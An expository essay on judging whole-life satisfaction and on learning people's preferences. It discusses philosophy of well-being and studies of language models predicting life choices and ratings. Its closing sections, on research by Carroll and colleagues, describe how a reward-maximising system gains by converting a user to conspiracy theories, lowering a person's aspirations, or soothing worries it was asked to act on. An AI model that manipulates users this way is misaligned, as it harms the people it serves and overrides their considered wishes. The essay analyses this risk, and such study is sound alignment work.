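The philosopher Fred Feldman raises a more basic doubt in *Whole Life Satisfaction Concepts of Happiness* (2008), where he argues against defining happiness as satisfaction with one's life as a whole. Such a definition must refer either to an attitude the person actually has at the time or to one she would have if she thought about her life. Someone absorbed in her garden all afternoon can be happy without having any attitude to her whole life. She can also be happy even if thinking about her life would have made her dissatisfied, because she might then have started to worry about things that had not been troubling her.

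Feldman is writing about happiness, but a designer faces the same choice. A system that waits for Ruth to judge her life unprompted will have few judgements to learn from, but if it asks her, the question itself may produce some of her answers. One reply is that people have many attitudes they are not thinking about. Ruth prefers tea to coffee even while she is asleep, in the sense that she would choose tea if someone offered her both. She could have a judgement of her life in the same sense, as long as different ordinary ways of asking would lead to roughly the same answer. The studies of question order suggest that this is often true of numerical ratings, but they don't show that it is true of everyone or of more detailed judgements.

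The philosopher Daniel Haybron doubts that people often have attitudes to their whole lives, and thinks the attitudes they do have can be rather arbitrary. In *Life Satisfaction, Ethical Reflection, and the Science of Happiness* (2007), he argues that how satisfied to be with one's life is partly an ethical question. For example, a person can have good reason to be satisfied with a hard life out of gratitude, or dissatisfied with a comfortable one out of ambition. Her satisfaction may therefore reflect the stance she has taken as much as how well her life is going.

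For example, Ruth might visit a sick friend on Saturday, feel grateful for her own health and put herself on step 8 of the ladder. On Monday, she might read about a former classmate who founded a hospital and choose step 5. She has learned nothing new about her own life, and she could defend both answers. A high correlation between ratings six years apart does not fully answer Haybron, because a person may take the same stance every time out of habit, even if another would be just as reasonable.

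Haybron's objection is more damaging to ratings than to comparisons. If gratitude equally raises Ruth's satisfaction with every life she might lead, it cancels out when she ranks them, as aspirations did. Her preference for midwifery could then be settled even if her rating of her life is not. But a person's rankings may have gaps.

### Careers that a person cannot rank

Suppose instead that Ruth has thought about the two careers for months and prefers neither. Her firm then adds £1,000 a year to its offer. She prefers the improved partnership to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to midwifery. She therefore cannot have been indifferent between midwifery and the original partnership, because if she had valued them exactly equally, she would now prefer the improved partnership to midwifery.

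This is known as the small-improvement test. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats the pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. A person may have good reasons for each, but they do not settle which to choose.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Chang argues that such options can still be comparable. Applied to Ruth's choice, her argument starts with a midwifery career that has constant night shifts and a hostile ward, and is clearly worse than the partnership. Tiny improvements then turn it into the midwifery career Ruth was offered. Chang doubts that a single tiny improvement could make two comparable careers incomparable. If she is right, the two careers Ruth was offered are comparable, even though neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". Like Heathwood's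 sequence of ever longer lives, the argument relies on the idea that no small step can make the crucial difference, which a critic may deny. Broome prefers to say that it is vague which option is better.

A forced choice hides all of this. If Ruth has to click on one career, and does so on many different days, she might choose each about half the time. She would produce the same record if she were indifferent or if she clicked without reading. An engineer can distinguish these cases only by including slightly improved options, as these invented choice rates show:

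| Ruth's state of mind | Midwifery over the original partnership | Improved partnership over midwifery | Improved over original partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, and attentive to small advantages | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Clicking at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unable to rank the two careers | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |

No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits the last row. The first two rates imply that midwifery has the same score as both versions of the partnership, so the two versions should have the same score. But Ruth consistently chooses the version with the higher salary, so their scores must differ. If she chooses the improved partnership over the original 98% of the time and each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting model puts the improved partnership about 0.7 above midwifery and the original about 0.7 below it. This model predicts that she will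 choose the improved partnership over midwifery 67% of the time instead of 50%, and over the original 81% of the time instead of 98%.

Ruth could show this pattern even if her ranking were complete and exact. She might find it hard to tell which of two very different careers ranks higher, but easily see that more money for the same job is better. Her choices between the careers would then be erratic because she lacked information, and shadowing a midwife for a week might settle the matter. If she still passed the small-improvement test after learning everything relevant, an incomplete ranking would be the better explanation, though an engineer could never be certain that she had nothing left to learn.

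Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that representing preferences by a utility function assumes that the preferences are complete. One alternative they list is to give each option several values instead of one. For example, midwifery might get 4 for security and 8 for usefulness, the original partnership 7 and 5, and the improved partnership 7.1 and 5. If a system ranked one option above another only when the first was at least as good on both values and better on one, it would rank the improved partnership above the original but would not rank either against midwifery.

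Such a system needs data that show when a person cannot choose, which Christiano and colleagues discarded. If Ruth's assistant let her say she could not choose and kept that answer, it would have direct evidence of which options she cannot rank, although she might also answer that way when she was tired.

### Noise and disagreement

A learner can treat a difference between Ruth's answers as noise if its cause varies from one occasion to the next and is something she would regard as irrelevant to her life, such as rain, a bad night's sleep or a slip of the finger. Averaging reduces such errors. The highest correlation that Schwarz and Strack give for repeated questions is 0.60. If single answers correlate at that level and their errors are independent, the average of four answers would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of another four.

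Averaging many answers does not remove an influence that is the same every time. Schwarz and Strack make this point about surveys, where a chance event affects only a few respondents but question order affects most of them. If the assistant always asked Ruth about her life after helping her with a difficult client, a thousand answers would be distorted in the same way as one. It would have to ask her at different times and after different conversations, and compare her answers.

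Averaging is a mistake when the answers differ for reasons Ruth would defend. Saturday's 8 and Monday's 5 average to 6.5, which reflects neither her gratitude nor her ambition. If two answers are ten years apart, her values may have changed. And if she cannot rank the two careers, more clicks would only make the engineer more confident in an even split, which the model wrongly treats as a sign that the careers are equally good. An assistant that followed the fitted scores would then recommend the partnership for an extra £1,000 a year, although that sum would not decide the matter for Ruth.

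## Do people's choices reveal the judgement, and can language models predict it?

Even if Ruth's choices were perfectly consistent, they might not match her view of which life would satisfy her more. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, studied how often such mismatches occur. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and about 6 hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

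### Choice and predicted satisfaction

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. Agreement varied somewhat with the wording of the question. Among the Denver patients, choices matched predicted life satisfaction in 89% of cases and each of two measures of happiness in 83%. A system that learned people's choices would therefore usually rank two options the same way predicted life satisfaction does.

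The disagreements mostly went in one direction. In the two-jobs example, 12% of the Denver patients expected to be better off with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being. Inattention is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

Disagreement was also more common in important decisions. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% of those who expected one fruit to make them happier than the other gave conflicting answers. When they chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% did, and nearly all of these students chose the practical career while expecting to be happier following their interests. The researchers based this scenario on decisions that students listed as important in their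 lives, and it closely resembles Ruth's. However, the students were asked about happiness, and their choices might have matched their answers more often if they had been asked about life satisfaction.

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the choices that predicted happiness did not explain. Across all the scenarios, predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to only 41%. In the career scenario, however, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%.

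Only 7% of students called their conflicting answers a mistake, although 23% expected to regret them. Asking the same people both questions may have encouraged them to give different answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was about two-thirds as large.

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, also found that people would trade some happiness for income, health, family, career success or education. On average, their sample (nearly 13,000 people, according to an earlier version of the paper) preferred every type of happiness to the other goods except health, and preferred feeling good to being satisfied with life. In the Denver result, life satisfaction matched choice best. The difference may come from how the questions were framed. A person asked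 which job would leave her more satisfied with life can take her income, health and family into account. If she has to trade satisfaction against those things, she may think of it as a separate feeling of contentment and value it less.

These results do not show that choice is the worse guide to a whole-life judgement. Ruth might expect to rate her life lower as a midwife, because of the night shifts, and still judge it the better life because she would be more useful. Her choice of midwifery would then express her judgement better than her predicted rating would. If she chose the partnership only to impress her former classmates, the rating might be the better guide. An engineer who saw only her choice could not tell which case applied.

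Benjamin and colleagues came closest to asking about whole lives in a short additional test. They asked students whether they would choose to be born in 1950 or 1990, and which they expected would make them happier. Most answered 1990 to both questions. Among those whose answers conflicted, more chose 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950 than the reverse.

### Choosing between completed lives

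In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) later asked people to choose between whole lives described in detail. They prepared 28 life stories, typically three to five paragraphs long. Each gives the person's job, household income, family, pastimes, and age and cause of death. One is about Mia, who plays folk music in a band with her brothers, never marries, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis.

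In each story, the researchers randomly varied the person's age at death, from 60 to 90, and household income, from a third below to a third above a typical figure for the job. They also varied the year of death and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work or good health. Respondents read two stories and answered, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In Parfit's terms, their answer expresses a global preference. The method is also close to the idea of showing people films of possible lives, except that respondents read a few paragraphs instead.

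The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the country's adult population. Each person judged six pairs in one survey, and most judged six more about four weeks later in a second survey, which repeated one pair from the first. The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer at once with a single letter, and in another it could reason first. It could not have read the survey results, because the researchers had not yet published them.

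People chose each story about half the time, so the correlation between two sets of answers equals the share of cases where they agree minus the share where they differ. A correlation of 0.22 means the answers agree in 61% of cases and differ in 39%.

| Answers to the same pair of stories | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, answering at once | 0.33 | 66% |
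| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, about four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

The model thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This makes sense because a stranger's answer reflects her own tastes and lapses of attention, so it predicts other people's answers poorly. A model that had learned what most people prefer would be more like an opinion poll, which usually predicts a person's vote better than one random neighbour's vote does.

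### Separating noise from disagreement

Abdel Haq and colleagues use the repeated pairs to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. They assume that each person has a true preference in every pair, which she follows on some occasions, and that she answers at random on the others. The random share that fits the data is 30%. Half of the random answers match the true preference by luck, so people give their true preference 85% of the time. Two answers by the same person agree if both match her true preference or both miss it:

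0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.745

This is the 74% in the table. If everyone had the same true preferences, two different people would also agree 74% of the time. They agree only 61% of the time, so some of their disagreement must come from different true preferences. The researchers estimate that for an average pair of lives, 80% of people truly prefer one and 20% the other.

If some people chose differently each time because they could not rank the two lives, the calculation would count those differences as noise.

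GPT-5.4 was more consistent than the people, giving the same answer to a repeated pair about 92% of the time when answering immediately and 94% when reasoning first. After allowing for the remaining noise, the researchers estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning first. Their calculation assumes that it guesses in the other pairs, so it would also side with the majority in about half of those. Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the data do not rule out a perfect score.

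### What the stories were worth

Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices to measure how much each feature of a life matters to people, which isn't needed to predict what they choose. The model has a separate term for each of the 28 stories, which captures everything in the story that the researchers did not vary, such as marriage, friendships and career. Dividing this term by the weight people gave to income expresses the story's value in money. For example, a value of 0.5 means that people liked the story as much as an average one with about 65% more income.

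They then did the same with the model's choices. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, its values rose one for one with people's across the 28 stories, and a straight line accounted for 84% of the variation. When it reasoned first, its values were more spread out and a straight line accounted for 58%. So reasoning made the model better at predicting choices but worse at reproducing how much people valued the stories. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a life, whereas weighing features against each other may depend more on intuition.

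The results for single features were less exact. The model's choices gave a longer life more weight relative to income than people's choices did, by about 44% when it answered at once and about 126% when it reasoned first. People's choices were too noisy to give a useful estimate for good health. The order of the stories also affected the model's choices. When it answered at once, this effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction.

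Like other values inferred from comparisons, these have no neutral level, so the researchers set the average story at zero. Respondents did not rate any story as good or bad in itself, and they did not judge their own lives. Someone who consistently preferred one story to another might think her own life better or worse than both.

The model may also have learned people's mistakes. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot yet be certain whether it recovers preferences or reproduces biases that look like preferences. If readers neglect how long a life lasts or give too much weight to how it ends, a model that imitates their choices well will reproduce those mistakes.

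### The typical person and the individual

Ruth's assistant needs to know what Ruth prefers, and most of the evidence from the life stories concerns the typical American. The estimates above show how much this matters. Suppose a program always knew which life the majority truly preferred. In an average pair, 80% of people share that preference and express it 85% of the time, while the other 20% choose the same life by mistake 15% of the time:

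0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71

A program that gives everyone the same answer could match at most 71% of people's answers, while a program given each person's true preference would match 85%. GPT-5.4 matched 66% to 68%, which is already close to the 71% limit. To do much better, it would have to learn how each person differs from the rest.

To help the model do this, the researchers told it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, which barely changed how well it predicted their choices. They then added the respondent's answers to eight questions about topics such as risk, money, hard work and the importance of a long life. The correlation between the model's choices and the respondent's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The extra information changed many of the model's choices, but overall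 it did not bring them closer to the respondent's.

An assistant that has talked to Ruth for months has much more information about her than eight questionnaire answers provide. It may have read about her sister, her complaint about the list of billed hours and her doubts about her clients, and such details could improve its predictions. The life-story experiment did not test this. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish whether language models can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

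### Predicting the rating itself

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four language models could predict how people rate their own lives. Accurate predictions would supply the level of satisfaction, which comparisons don't provide. The researchers used World Values Survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave the models a description of each person, including income, health, education, marital status and sense of freedom, and asked how satisfied the person was with life.

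The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, depending on the model. An ordinary linear regression was off by 1.37, but it had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the ratings of 80% of the sample, while the language models received no such training. The researchers also asked the models for a rating from 0 to 10 although the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added to the models' errors. Even so, an error of more than a point and a half is large on a scale where most of the interesting differences are one or two points.

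The models did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below. They also gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education. They understated differences between countries. After allowing for people's circumstances, countries' actual averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of half a point or less.

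In another experiment, the researchers gave the models made-up studies that linked absurd circumstances to life satisfaction. One study might report, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion are less so. The models then predicted ratings for people in circumstances that the studies had not mentioned and whose descriptions fell between these two in wording, such as hearing messages from mythical beings. For three of the four models, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording moved from one end to the other. The researchers conclude that these models rely on similarities of language when they should rely on what the words mean for a person's life.

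In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) tested six newer models in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. Each model received a profile built from several dozen of a person's survey answers, excluding those about happiness and life satisfaction, and predicted a rating from 1 to 10.

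The models reproduced the link between income and average satisfaction fairly well. In the survey, each step up a ten-step income scale went with a rating 0.22 points higher, compared with 0.24 to 0.28 points in the predictions. But within income groups, the predictions varied less than the real ratings. The standard deviation of people's ratings within these groups averaged about 2.17, and that of the predictions was 24% to 60% lower. The predictions did correctly vary more among poorer people than among richer ones.

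A good model's predictions can vary less than people's ratings, so low variation alone doesn't show that a model is bad. If a profile accounts for a quarter of the variance in ratings, the best possible predictions will have half the standard deviation of the ratings, because the square root of a quarter is a half. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions compressed the ratings too. The predictions miss differences between people with similar profiles, and those differences are likely to make a prediction for one person wrong.

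Ruth and her cousin Miriam are an extreme case. Their survey profiles could be nearly identical, and a model would then predict nearly the same rating for both, perhaps a 7, even though only Ruth is content. The model could tell them apart only if the profiles contained some sign of their different aspirations.

In a separate test, Powdthavee gave profiles of 2,000 people to Claude Sonnet 5, changing only the stated income. The model's prediction rose by about 0.15 points on average for each step up in income. That may be a fair estimate for a population, but an assistant that applied it to Ruth would count the partnership's higher salary in its favour even if she had decided that she already earned enough.

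*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports much higher accuracy, about 93.5%, for language models working from descriptions in ordinary sentences. This kind of accuracy measures how often a model puts people in the right category, and choosing a category is easier than predicting a rating on a ten-point scale. Accuracy also depends on how many people are in each category. If 90% of a sample were satisfied, a program that called everyone satisfied would be right 90% of the time and would miss every dissatisfied person.

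### Prediction and reward

A language model may be able to predict Ruth's judgement even if its training never rewards it for acting on that prediction. Abdel Haq and colleagues got GPT-5.4's choices by telling it to answer as an adult American and pick a life. Feedback training depends on Ruth's clicks instead. Suppose the assistant could predict that Ruth would choose a midwife's life over a law partner's, but she tends to click on replies that praise her legal career. Training on her clicks would make such praise more likely, even though the model might still predict her choice correctly if asked.

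An engineer could connect the two by making the prediction the reward. The assistant would describe the life each piece of advice would probably lead to, a second model would predict how Ruth would rate that life, and training would favour advice with high predicted ratings. This would at least direct the assistant towards her life as a whole, but it would also reward the assistant for exploiting the second model's errors. If that model gave education too much weight, as most of those that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested did, the assistant would learn to recommend another degree. If its predictions depended on wording, the assistant could raise its score by describing the same life more attractively.

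## Which judgement should count when a person changes?

Suppose an assistant could predict exactly how Ruth will rate her life in ten years. Ten years of midwifery would change what she cares about, and ten years as a partner would change it in other ways. If she would be glad of her choice in both cases, the assistant could not decide what to advise from these predictions alone, even though both are accurate.

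Parfit discusses a smaller case of this kind. He can spend the evening at a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he stays at home and never regrets it. On one theory, his lack of regret shows that reading gave him the better evening. But if he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either, and the theory would imply that the party was better. Each evening would then be better than the other, which is a contradiction.

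Parfit responds by counting the preferences he would have had in each alternative and comparing their strength. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read *King Lear*, reading gives him the better evening. On this view, the best alternative for a person is the one in which she would have the strongest desires and preferences fulfilled. Parfit can therefore say that someone missed a better life even if she was always glad of the one she led.

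For Ruth, the repair requires comparing how glad she would be as a midwife with how glad she would be as a law partner, when only one of these future Ruths will ever exist. A preference learner would not help much, because the scores fitted to each future Ruth's choices would have their own unit and zero point.

Strong gladness can also be a poor guide. In *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman imagines Mary, who has four children, a happy career and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad, as people are when they have been prudent. Harman uses the case against the rule that a person should do whatever she would be more glad to have done, which favours having the fifth child. Parfit's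 repair differs slightly because it concerns what is best for Mary and can also count her other desires, such as having enough money. But if her preference for the life she has is strong enough to outweigh those desires, his repair favours the fifth child too.

### How gladness can mislead

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad they did it. Harman reconstructs the reasoning in four steps, which in Ruth's case would be:

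1. Ruth predicts that if she becomes a midwife, she will later prefer to have done so, and that this preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be worse at knowing or evaluating things by then, she should have that preference now.
3. So Ruth should now prefer to become a midwife.
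4. So she should become one.

Harman's everyday example is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that tomorrow she will be glad she worked, so she stays in. This seems like good reasoning, but a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did. Harman thinks the girl should wait, so one of the steps must be wrong.

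Harman argues that the young mother can fully accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. Harman therefore disagrees with a critic who would reject the first step by saying that love warps the mother's judgement.

Harman therefore rejects the second step. It seems plausible because a similar principle seems to hold for beliefs. If Ruth knew that she would reasonably believe something tomorrow, with no loss of evidence or judgement, she would have good reason to believe it today. A belief is meant to be true, and the truth does not change overnight. But which preferences are reasonable can change, because people come to love someone new. Before she conceives, the girl has no child to love, so she does not yet have the reason that will later justify being glad.

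She would also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had in her twenties. By the same reasoning, she should both conceive now and not conceive now. Harman thinks this shows that the reasoning is mistaken, but not why. Someone could conclude only that both choices are reasonable, but Harman argues that conceiving at fourteen would be unreasonable.

The reasoning about the paper works because working is the better choice, which is both why Harman should work and why she will be glad she did. Later gladness is good evidence for a choice unless something undermines it. Harman says it can be undermined by attachment to a person, or by being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The second could easily apply to Ruth, who after ten years as a partner might be unable to imagine wanting to be a midwife.

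R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar conclusion in *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his book on regret. He defines fully regretting something as preferring that it had gone otherwise, so that one would change it if one could, and affirming it as preferring that it had not gone otherwise. Wallace argues that affirming the people we love and the projects that give our lives meaning commits us to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. A young mother who affirms her child must therefore affirm her decision to conceive. But her inability to regret the decision does not justify it after the fact. She can affirm it and still believe that it was unjustified at the time, as the review of *The View from Here* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains.

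Wallace extends this commitment to much earlier events. If a war brought someone's grandparents together, her attachment to her own children seems to commit her to affirming the war. He concludes that, for all anyone knows, people's attachments may commit them to affirming atrocities.

His argument affects how to read one of the five statements on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, "if I could live it over, I would change almost nothing". A mother might give it a 7 because any change to her early life would have meant her daughter was never born. Her answer would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence of how well those early years went. A preference learner that treated her answer as approval of everything that happened to her would recommend the same early life to other people.

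### Standards that have fallen

Attachment gives a person a good reason to affirm a flawed life. People can also come to accept a bad life because they have stopped expecting anything better. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so measures of satisfaction understate how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and did not complain until a government programme taught them that they could demand better.

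If satisfaction equals the value of a life minus the level the person aspires to, as assumed earlier, a woman whose life has a value of 3 and who aspires to 9 has a satisfaction of −6. If years of disappointment reduce her aspiration to 2, her satisfaction rises to 1, although her life is no better. A model that predicted a satisfaction of 1 would represent her present judgement correctly, but its accuracy would not settle whether an assistant should conclude that she needs no help.

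Dismissing every judgement that has adapted to circumstances would be dangerous. Adults who have been deaf since birth often say they are glad that nobody cured them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises the view that such preferences are merely adaptive. Harman agrees that these preferences are not misguided, since deafness has shaped who these people are and they can reasonably value that. But she does not think their gladness shows that being deaf is as good as being able to hear. She says that question needs separate evidence. Her own conclusion, that parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, is controversial.

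Lowering one's aspirations can also be wise. Elster distinguishes preferences that shift without a person's noticing from those she deliberately trains herself to have. Miriam might decide with a therapist that her aspiration of 9 is making her miserable and work to lower it. The effect on her satisfaction would be the same as if her firm had slowly worn her down, so an engineer who saw only her ratings could not tell which had happened.

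### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make some of life's largest choices on the basis of what they care about now, so Ruth may not be able to avoid these problems that way. An experience can teach a person something she could not have learned without it, and can also change what she most cares about. In Paul's invented example, a person is deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends who have done so say it is wonderful, but they now judge it as vampires. Paul's main real example is becoming a parent. Since a person cannot know beforehand what such a life will be like for her, Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out.

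In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman replies that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance, and that even if it weren't, a woman could rely on what other parents tell her. She also considers an objection based on her earlier argument, that parents who say having children was a good decision may be reporting only that they are glad their own children exist. Ruth would need the same care when asking midwives about their work. She would learn more by asking about their nights, their pay and their colleagues than by asking whether they were glad they had trained.

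Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of the value that each assigns to an option. In this invented example, the later Ruth is the one who would exist if she chose that career:

| | Ruth at twenty | Ruth now | Ruth after ten years in the career |
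|---|---|---|---|
| Midwifery | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Partnership | 8 | 5 | 9 |

If Ruth gives 80% of the weight to her present self and 20% to the later one, midwifery scores 6.2 and the partnership 5.8. If she moves 10 percentage points from her present self to her twenty-year-old self, midwifery scores 5.9 and the partnership 6.1. So a small weight on an old ambition reverses the advice. Ruth's present self has to choose the weights. Like Parfit's repair, the method needs a common scale for all these selves.

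### The fully informed self

Perhaps we should count the judgement Ruth would make if she knew everything relevant. Philosophers call theories that use this standard full-information accounts. Parfit quotes an early version from Henry Sidgwick, in which a person's good is what he would now want if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Norlin (1995) describes the standard as what a person's fully informed self, or "Ideal Advisor", would want her to pursue.

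These accounts are obviously attractive when preferences are adaptive. If Nussbaum's villagers would want clean water as soon as they knew they could have it, then clean water is good for them whatever they said before. Loeb (1995), who rejects these accounts, traces their appeal to two strong intuitions, about motivation and knowledge. Roughly, Ruth's good should be something she could come to want, but she can be mistaken about it.

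Sidgwick himself gave up this account because a person might know all the facts and still want something irrational. Parfit mentions John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he could do useful work in mathematics.

A different objection is that nobody could be fully informed in the required way. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post by gwern, presents Sobel's argument as a series of ways the adviser could get to know these lives.

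The adviser might learn about the lives from descriptions alone. But if some things can be learned only by experience, as Paul also holds, the descriptions would leave them out. Alternatively, the adviser might live each life in turn and remember them all. As a midwife, she would then remember having been a partner, a nun and a sailor. The real Ruth would have no such memories, and might find her first delivery astonishing partly because she had never known anything like it.

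The last option is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then remember loving each life while she lived it and thinking little of the others. To reach a verdict, she would have to weigh these judgements, and her way of weighing them would be one more standpoint. Sobel also argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that a fully informed adviser would lack limitations that help make people able to value things as they do.

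*Against Utilitarianism* replies that Sobel demands too much. His argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake, and almost any way of evaluating lives would fail that test. People compare lives imperfectly all the time. A reader's comment on the post adds that if some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer another, the lives may simply be incomparable. This is a reasonable defence of using better information. An assistant can correct Ruth's false belief that she would fail the midwifery examinations without considering all her possible lives. But anyone who accepts this defence must also accept that the fully informed Ruth will sometimes have no answer about which life is better, most likely when a choice would greatly change her.

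Another comment quotes an argument by David Enoch. If a watch tracks the time, people have a reason to keep its battery charged. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason, since even a dying watch would be right. Similarly, if a person's judgement is what makes her life good, it is unclear why anyone should improve the judgement first. Correcting it makes sense if the judgement is about something independent of it, but then it is only evidence of how good her life is.

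Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority over the person she advises. According to Beaulieu's thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati thinks these accounts identify a person with her current motives, so they cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals can count among her motives. Ruth's wish to be braver could then help determine what her informed self would advise. Ruth might still wonder why she should follow that advice if her informed self had lived a thousand lives and no longer cared about her sister.

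### When a system can change the person

So far, Ruth has changed because of her own choices and circumstances. An assistant that talks to her every day may also change her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed reward function. This model adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard she uses to evaluate it.

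In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first hates conspiracy theories, so showing him some earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each further dose earns +100. Suppose that doing nothing always earns 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, three doses earn:

−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

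With one step, the system would leave Bob alone. With two, converting him and leaving him alone would score equally. With three or more, it would do best by converting him.

Lowering someone's standards can increase a system's reward for the same reason. Helping Miriam become a midwife would raise her satisfaction from −4 to −1. Persuading her to aspire to 3 instead of 9 would raise it to 2, even though she stayed in her present job. A system that is rewarded for her satisfaction and has time for only one of these would get more reward by persuading her.

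The persuasion may be unpleasant at first. Suppose Miriam loses 30 points once because she resents being told to expect less. Afterwards she gains 3 points a year more than the best she could do with her old standards, so she makes up the loss in ten years. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the person.

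Their own example is Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned from training that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her worries, and she ends up eating badly and truly satisfied. At the time of her request, Alice would have been horrified by this outcome.

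Comparisons between lives are less vulnerable to lowered standards than ratings are, because a person judges both lives by the same aspirations. After the persuasion, Miriam would still rank midwifery above her present job. But a system that learns from comparisons could still gain by changing her ranking, for instance by convincing her that her present job is the best one.

### Eight definitions of alignment

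A designer has to decide which of a person's reward functions should score the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities. The last column applies each to Bob over three steps, starting before he has seen any conspiracy theories:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | Converts him (+100) |
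| Final reward | Bob at the end, judging every step | Converts him (+300) |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start, judging every step | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system must not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
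| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to the two objectives that convert Bob. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training chatbots on feedback resembles final reward, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Training on simulated hindsight would also rely on a later judgement, although the person need not have been influenced yet. The model does not measure how much today's chatbots change their users.

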